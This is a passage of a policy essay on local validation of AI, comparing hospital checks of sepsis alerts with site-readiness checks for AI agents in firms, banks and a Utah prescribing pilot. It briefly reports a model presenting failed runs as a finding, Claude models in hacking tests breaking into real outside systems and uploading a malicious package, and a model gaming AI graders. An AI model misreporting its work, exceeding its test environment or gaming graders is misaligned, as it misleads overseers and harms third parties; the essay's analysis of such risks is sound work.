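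The case for validating AI locally resembles the case for these laboratory rules. A laboratory doesn't repeat the manufacturer's studies, but it can't rely on them alone, because its staff, equipment and patients may differ from those in the studies. The rules require more of a laboratory that modifies a test, and a similar requirement would suit a hospital that has retrained a model. The rules also largely exempt simple tests with a low risk of error, and a rule for AI could likewise exempt a model that predicts missed appointments.

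Laboratories can often do this with few samples. In one common method, a laboratory tests 20 healthy people and accepts the manufacturer's normal range if no more than two fall outside it. If the range is right, 5% of healthy people should fall outside it, and the laboratory will accept it about 92% of the time. If 20% of healthy local people fall outside it, the laboratory will still accept it about 21% of the time. This check is rough but accepted as useful, and a small hospital's test of a sepsis alert on 19 cases is no worse in principle.

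The laboratory rules also cover how results are delivered. A laboratory must have a system that sends results accurately and promptly, including through electronic interfaces. If a result suggests that a patient's life is in immediate danger, the laboratory must alert the person responsible immediately. American hospitals that use AI have no equivalent duty to test the data feed or to make sure that a warning reaches someone.

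The comparison is weaker for checking whether the answers are right. A laboratory can run the same blood through its old and new machines and compare the results that day. A hospital can't do that with a sepsis alert, because the outcome comes later, doctors disagree about which patients had sepsis, and treatment changes what happens. A model with operational inputs may also depend on why the doctor ordered a test, which has little effect on a potassium reading. The checks on the data feed and message delivery carry over to AI fairly well, but the quick accuracy check carries over best to tools with a clear answer, such as those that look for fractures or predict blood-culture results.

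Outside programmes also send laboratories samples with hidden values and compare the laboratories' results with one another. A similar programme for AI could send the same invented patient records to many hospitals. This would help only if each hospital ran the records through its own live data feed, because a tool can fail on data in a different format, as the Toronto kidney model did with images. The programme would still test only the software and the connection, not the staff.

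### What American hospitals report

The best figures on practice come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. Two publications based on it seem to show a large improvement from 2023 to 2024. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 61% of those hospitals evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. A federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated at least some of the models for accuracy and 74% for bias.

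Most of the apparent jump comes from comparing two different measures. The survey asked hospitals whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. Chang and colleagues give results for both years.

| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
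| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all models after launch | not asked | 58% |

The 61% and 44% in the Minnesota study almost match the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so both sets of figures probably measure the same thing. Measured consistently, the share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed, but those that tested did so more thoroughly, especially for bias.

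The question about evaluation stayed the same in both years, but the question about use changed. In 2023 hospitals chose from a list that included machine learning, other models and neither. In 2024 they answered yes or no for each kind of model. Some hospitals may have reported a tool in 2024 that they would have left out under the 2023 wording, so the rise in use from 66% to 71% in the federal figures is less certain. Different hospitals also responded each year. The Minnesota study's figure of 65% for 2023 comes from the same survey.

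### What counts as an evaluation

A hospital could truthfully say that it had evaluated a model after doing very little. The survey asked about evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system" and gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. It did not ask how many patients the evaluation covered, whether it took place before launch, who carried it out or what the hospital did about the result. A hospital would give the same answer whether the vendor had checked 30 charts or the model had run silently for six months. The survey also did not ask how many alerts staff received or whether anyone responded to them, so it can't show how many hospitals had tested a model in their workflow.

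The phrase "or health system" also matters, because a system with nine hospitals can test a model once and all nine can then say they have evaluated it. One test may be enough if the hospitals resemble each other, as the results at Mass General Brigham suggest they can, but it isn't a test at each site. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, reported testing most or all of their models for accuracy, and the same share reported doing so for bias. The two figures could match because a few head offices answered for many hospitals, though the survey can't confirm this.

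The respondents, usually chief information officers, also didn't always know what their hospitals had tested. In 2024, 15% said they didn't know how many models their hospital had tested for accuracy, 21% said the same about bias and 18% about monitoring. If Chang and colleagues counted these answers in their totals, as their notes suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no models for accuracy, and nearly all the others that didn't report testing were unsure. That is worrying, because a hospital whose technology chief can't find out about a test probably isn't using its results to set thresholds.

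About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, location and similar factors. They couldn't correct for the possibility that hospitals with good AI oversight were more willing to fill in a survey about it, so the true figures may be lower.

### Which hospitals lag

Independent hospitals, critical access hospitals and those without the market-leading records system use predictive models less often and are less likely to test them.

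| Hospitals | Used predictive models, 2024 | Tested most or all for accuracy, 2023 | Same, 2024 | Tested most or all for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% |
| With the market-leading records vendor | 90% | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| With other vendors | 50% | 53% | 52% | 45% |

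The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive models. In each pair, the group that already tested more improved by about 10 points, while the other changed little. The gap between system hospitals and independent ones grew from 22 points to 35. The small fall among independent hospitals could be due to chance, because only about 170 of those that responded in 2024 used predictive models, giving a margin of error of about 7 points. Chance is less likely to explain why they showed no clear improvement.

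The pairs in the table overlap, since a small rural hospital is more likely to be independent and to have a cheaper records system. The table therefore can't show whether the leading vendor makes testing easier or whether hospitals that can afford its system can also afford analysts. The University of Minnesota study found less evaluation at hospitals with fewer resources. Its lead researcher, Paige Nong, points out that these hospitals buy their models ready-made. So the hospitals with the least information about how a model was built are also the least likely to check it.

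Independent hospitals' low use of AI hides part of their testing problem. In 2024, about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive models without reporting that they had tested most of them for accuracy (59% of the 37% that used any). The figure for hospitals in health systems was similar, at 21%. But if independent hospitals start using AI as widely as hospitals in health systems and their rate of testing stays the same, their figure will rise to about half.

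Most hospitals already have the committees that guidance recommends. In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had a committee or task force specifically responsible for evaluating them, and 74% held more than one group or person accountable. Only 57% had tested most or all of their models for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of them after launch. Setting up a committee seems easier than getting it to test every tool, which is a reason for certifiers to check results as well as structure.

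The 2024 survey closed in September, before the model-card duty began and a year before the Joint Commission's guidance appeared, so it can't show whether either one changed what hospitals do. Future surveys could, and they would be more useful if they also asked whether the hospital tested its sepsis alert before staff saw it, how many septic patients the test included, whether the hospital changed the threshold or rejected the tool as a result, and who answers the alerts at night.

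## Whether AI agents in firms need the same checks

Firms outside medicine are starting to face the same problem as hospitals. They buy AI agents and connect them to their own files, customers and staff. These agents use software tools to carry out multi-step work with limited human direction. An agent might issue refunds, draft contracts or change a website's code. The firm could first run a site-readiness check, which tests whether the agent and the firm work together well enough for the agent to go live.

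In hospitals, the argument for such a check has four premises:

1. Results depend on the site.
2. The vendor can't see how they depend on it.
3. Errors are costly.
4. A check before launch catches enough errors to be worth its price.

The argument for checking an AI agent in each firm depends on four conditions. The agent's performance must vary between firms, since otherwise one central test would be enough. The vendor must be unable to see why the agent did badly at a particular firm, or the vendor could fix it. Errors must do enough harm that the firm can't just correct them as they come up. Finally, the check must catch a good share of the errors, because one that missed most of them would be of little use.

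### How much results differ between firms

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round from October 2026, in which Epoch graded six models on five kinds of task by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

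Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer versions of both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it. A manager at Epoch who chose by the index would have missed the 17-point gap on the organisation's own work.

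This is good evidence that general benchmarks can miss what matters to an employer, but it comes from a single employer. Another research organisation might get the same ranking as Epoch. If so, what the benchmarks miss would depend on the type of work, and both organisations could use the same test.

The type of work seems to matter a lot. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, made with 14 specialist partners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A bank and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different models without testing anything themselves. To show that results also depend on the firm, someone would have to run the same models on the same type of work at several firms.

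The evidence is clearer that results depend on how a firm connects a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses a provider adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6.2 Astra in both setups, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that the model achieved a perfect score only with the adapter.

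| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Adding the adapter to the older model improved results by 37 points, while upgrading the model without the adapter improved them by less than 8. Hospitals have no comparison that separates the effect of a better model from the effect of a better connection this clearly.

In the standard setup, turning GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort down from maximum to medium cut its score to 38.6% and raised the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $48,000, because the model needed more moves to finish a game. With the adapter, the score stayed above 98% at both settings. Many office tasks probably depend less than puzzle games on remembering a long series of moves, but a firm that lowered the reasoning effort to save money could still pay more for worse results.

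Field experiments with programmers have also given very different results in different places. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests code by giving it to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised completed tasks by about 26%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the research group METR, studied 16 developers on large open-source projects they already knew well. The study randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks, and the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

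The two studies used different tools and measures and recruited different people, so nobody knows how much of the contrast comes from the codebases. The tools are also old, and METR wrote in February 2026 that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. The finding most likely to last is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. They thought it had made them about 20% faster, so a firm that asks its staff whether an agent is helping may get the wrong answer.

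### What the vendor can see

Agent vendors often know more about their customers' results than the makers of sepsis alerts do. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can log failed steps and, if the contract allows, read users' requests. The vendor can also correct a fault for every customer at once. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the setup, but OpenAI can tell all its customers to use the adapter, so they don't each have to discover this themselves. The ARC Prize results therefore support the first premise but count against the second.

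A log rarely shows whether an agent's work was right. The vendor of a refund agent can see that a payment went through, but it may not know that the customer had already received a replacement. Firms also have standards they have never fully written down. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. An outsider might have counted the model's version as a success because the data was there.

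Benchmarks based on real work narrow this gap. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. But these benchmarks spread their tasks over many fields. GDPx has about 19 tasks in each of its 11 fields. If graders passed or failed each task, a score of 50% in one field would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so a law firm can't conclude much from a small difference between two models' legal scores.

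The second premise is therefore weaker for agents than for sepsis alerts, but it still holds. Vendors can see and fix many problems with the connection, though they usually need the customer to tell them whether the result was any good.

### Which errors are expensive

A missed case of sepsis can kill a patient, while many of an agent's errors take only a few minutes to fix. If a coding agent breaks a test copy of a website, a programmer can restore the previous version. A payment to a fraudster is harder to reverse, and a firm cannot take back personal data once a stranger has read it. The harm an error can do therefore varies between agents, and even for a single agent it can depend on which actions the firm allows.

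Errors also do more harm when they look like results. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A plausible mistake in a report is harder to notice than a program crash, and the report may go straight to a client unless a reviewer knows enough to question it.

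Small error rates add up when several agents work in sequence. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that flawed decisions spread when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If five agents in a row each handle 95% of cases correctly and none catches an earlier mistake, only about 77% of cases come out right, even though each agent's vendor could accurately advertise 95%.

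Much of the cost of an agent's faults falls on the firm that uses it. According to the same article, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use a standard clause to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Because its liability is capped, a vendor has less reason than its customer to look for rare, expensive faults.

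### The case for launching small and learning

Most of the good arguments against a long check before launch apply to agents in firms but not to sepsis alerts. A firm can often correct an agent by rewriting an instruction and see the effect the same afternoon, whereas a hospital that wants different output from a sepsis model has to change its threshold or get it retrained.

Test results for agents also go out of date quickly. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects to an acceptable standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, although better supporting software contributed to the rise. If Epoch's two rounds of testing are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's gained nothing. A firm that finished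 a three-month check of Fable 5.1 in October would have had results for a model that Anthropic replaced in November.

A limited launch avoids much of this delay. The firm gives the agent a small share of its real work, watches the results and gives it more if that goes well. Staff also see how customers and colleagues react, which a replay of old tasks can't show. Epoch did something like this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work.

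A firm can compare the two approaches with a simple calculation. A check before launch is worth its price if

p × c × L > K

where p is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, c is the chance that the check catches it, L is what the fault would cost if the firm found it only after launch, and K is the cost of the check, including the delay.

Suppose p is 10%, c is 60%, and L, the loss a fault would cause before anyone noticed it, is $500,000. The check is then worth up to $30,000. If the firm first gives the agent only 2% of the work, and the loss shrinks in proportion, L falls to $10,000 and the check is worth up to $600, which would pay for perhaps a day of an employee's time.

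The loss shrinks in proportion to the agent's share of the work when it consists of many small mistakes, such as wrong refunds of $20, but not when one action can do most of the damage. An agent with permission to delete the customer database can delete it on the first day, even if it handles only 2% of the work. L stays at $500,000, and the full check is still worth $30,000.

A firm also learns less from a limited launch if nobody measures the results. The developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had done the work themselves. To learn from a small launch, a firm needs similar tasks done without the agent to compare against, or at least a record of how often staff had to correct it.

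A firm also can't count on an agent adapting to what it is told. Epoch's style examples didn't prevent the cluttered graphic. Mowshowitz collected early users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Rewriting an instruction can be an easy fix, but someone has to check that it worked.

### What stays the same when the model changes

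Some of what a check examines stays in place when the model changes. The firm decides which files an agent can open, how much it can spend and whose approval it needs, and it employs the people who review the agent's work. When the vendor releases a new version, the new model gets the same access and reviewers, so any mistakes in how the firm set these up carry over.

Much can depend on this kind of configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

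Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the connection and partly to the models. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and a more cautious model might have stopped. But without the connection, even a reckless model couldn't have reached anyone else's systems. The testers could probably have found the fault beforehand by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. Hacking tests are an extreme case because the models are supposed to attack something, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an office agent would cause harm.

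A firm shouldn't rely on the model's own caution in place of limits on access. Some tasks in the GDPx benchmark test whether an agent asks for permission before acting and avoids leaking personal data. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the group of tasks that includes these, and Fable 5.2, the previous best, scored 9.3%, according to the benchmark's makers, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz doubts that such tests measure the right thing. If they do, the best model is still far from reliable, and a firm that switched from Astra to Fable could end up with a much less cautious agent.

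It makes sense to test an agent's model and its permissions on different schedules, because the model often changes faster. The firm can save a set of its own tasks and run them automatically whenever the vendor updates the model, which might take an evening. It needs to recheck permissions and reviewers only when it changes them, connects the agent to a new system or gives the agent a new job. This answers most of the complaint that checks go out of date, because the firm doesn't have to repeat the slow checks of permissions and reviewers for every model.

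### A check in proportion to the risk

How much testing an agent needs depends mainly on the worst thing it could do before anyone noticed. The examples below are illustrations.

| The agent's job | Harm that is hard to undo | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting charts that an employee edits | Little, if the employee reads them closely | A few dozen past tasks, then a small launch |
| Issuing refunds of up to $50 | Small each time, but it adds up | Past tasks, a parallel run, a daily spending limit and sampled review |
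| Changing live systems or moving large sums | Severe, possibly from one action | Every step below, with a person approving each action at first |

A full check would have six steps.

1. Sample the firm's own past tasks. Staff should draw them at random, because the ones people remember tend to be unusual, and add some rare but dangerous cases that they score separately. Most firms have far more data for this than a hospital with a sepsis alert. A company that handles 100 invoices a day gets as many test cases in one day as the two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham got in five and a half months. If one agent completes 65% of such tasks and another 82%, about 100 tasks for each will usually be enough to tell them apart. But even if an agent makes no serious error in 100 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

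The firm has to hide the finished work from the agent during the test. If last year's approved contract is still in a shared folder, the agent can copy it, much as Epic's first sepsis model could use an antibiotic order as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Employees should grade at least some of the results, without knowing which ones came from the agent. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly.

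2. Run the agent in parallel without effect, as in a hospital's silent mode, and record what it would do with live work. This is a less complete test for an agent than for an alert, because an agent's later steps depend on how people respond to its earlier ones. If it would have asked a customer for a receipt, no receipt will arrive. The firm can test the later steps on a copy of its systems, with employees playing the customers.

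3. List the permissions. The list should cover every system the agent can read, change or send information to, including those it can reach through an employee's account. The firm then removes any access that the sampled tasks didn't need and tries a few forbidden actions to confirm that the software blocks them. Telling the agent not to open the payroll file doesn't count as blocking it.

4. Measure the reviewers' capacity. Suppose an agent produces 300 pieces of work a day and each takes four minutes to review. That is 20 hours of reviewing. One employee with six free hours will get through 90 pieces, or 30%. If that person spots 80% of the errors in them, the firm catches only 24% of all errors, for the same reason that a sepsis alert achieves little when nobody is free to answer it. Managers can measure the 80% by adding a few deliberate mistakes and counting how many the reviewer finds.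 An agent that often asks for permission is safer, but each request also uses up some of those six hours.

5. Widen the agent's authority in stages. It might start by reading files and proposing actions, then act with approval, and later act alone within a spending limit while someone reviews a sample. The firm should decide before it starts what result allows the next stage and what result sends the agent back a stage.

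6. Rehearse a shutdown. Someone withdraws the agent's access during an ordinary working day and times how long it takes to stop. The firm learns what happens to half-finished jobs and whether anyone still knows how to do the work by hand. It should also settle who can order a shutdown at the weekend.

These steps mostly address different faults, so a firm with little time can choose among them. For an agent that only writes drafts, the sample of past tasks is the most useful. For one with access to money or live systems, the list of permissions and the shutdown rehearsal come first, because they limit the damage from errors that a sample of 100 tasks would probably miss.

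### Utah's staged approval of an AI that prescribes

A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 gives an AI authority in stages for a job in which errors could hurt people. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages.

| Patients | What the physician does | What this means for a bad prescription |
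|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already have started treatment |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | It may go unnoticed |

The stages are well suited to finding common faults. If the AI made a certain mistake with one patient in 50, and the physician could recognise it, the physician would have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once in the first 100 patients. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. If the physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, the rarer mistake would take about a year on average to appear in the sample.

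The pilot protects against rare mistakes mostly by limiting the AI to a short list of topical treatments, such as creams, which generally carry less risk than drugs that patients swallow. This limit applies to every patient, however few prescriptions the physician checks. It also makes the second stage easier to justify, since a few days of the wrong cream will rarely do lasting harm. A firm that wants to review an agent's work afterwards should first ask whether a late correction would still help.

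A firm that copies this design should add a pass mark, because completing 100 cases doesn't justify lighter review if the reviewer had to correct ten of them. The firm could require no more than two serious corrections in 100 cases. An agent that needed serious correction in 1% of cases would pass 92% of the time, and one that needed it in 5% would pass about 12% of the time. The count should start again after a major change to the model, since the first 100 cases are weaker evidence about its replacement. With a new version every month or two, an agent that handles few cases might never leave the first stage. That may be right for a risky job, but the firm should check whether it is likely before buying the agent, because an agent that stays in the first stage will save much less.

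### Rules for banks and guidance from Singapore

American banks have had guidance on testing the models they buy since 2011, long before AI agents were on sale. According to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2011 guidance required banks to validate models independently, review each one at least once a year, obtain evidence from vendors about how they had developed their products, and plan for the loss of a vendor.

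In April 2026 three regulators replaced this with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators state that a similar model may carry different risks at two banks, which is the first premise of the argument for local checks. They also warn that a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits how it uses the model or monitors it more closely. This exception is similar to the limited launch that opponents of long checks prefer.

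The regulators say it is sound practice for a bank to understand the design, underlying data and performance of a vendor's model. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If the bank has the model customised, it should document and justify the changes. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code and data. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the new text has no fixed schedule for validation and no explicit call for contingency plans. The lack of a call for contingency plans would matter for a bank that handed part of its daily work to one vendor's agent.

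The guidance does not apply directly to AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves both out of scope. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary credit-scoring model but not an agent that could move customers' money.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The 2011 rules were written for models that turn data into a number and stay the same long enough for an annual review. American Banker's article accepts that applying them rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. But much of the new text would suit agents, including the advice to monitor vendors' products and limit a model's use until it has been validated. The regulators could have applied those parts to agents and left out the rest.

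Banks that use AI agents still have to control the risk, even though the guidance excludes agents and there is no official description of an adequate test. Regulators expect a bank's general risk management to guide its controls on anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance isn't enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The American Banker article predicts that examiners will ask banks how they test their agents and who challenges the results.

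The OCC's bulletin announced a forthcoming request for information on model risk that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would only gather views and evidence, and new guidance would take longer. It would be a good opportunity to collect missing data, such as how often staff reverse an agent's actions and whether tests before launch predicted the errors.

In January 2026, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. It has four parts. Deployers should assess and limit the risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's independence and its access to tools and data. They should hold people accountable for the agent and set checkpoints at which a person has to approve its actions. They should use technical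 controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before launch. They should also tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

This is closer to a site-readiness check than anything in the American bank guidance, and it rightly treats permissions as something to settle before launch. It lets deployers decide how many tasks to test and what error rate to accept, just as the Joint Commission and CHAI leave such decisions to hospitals. Clinical laboratories have an easier starting point because they can check a manufacturer's stated accuracy. If agent vendors stated an error rate for a particular job and set of permissions, a firm could check the claim on a hundred of its own tasks.
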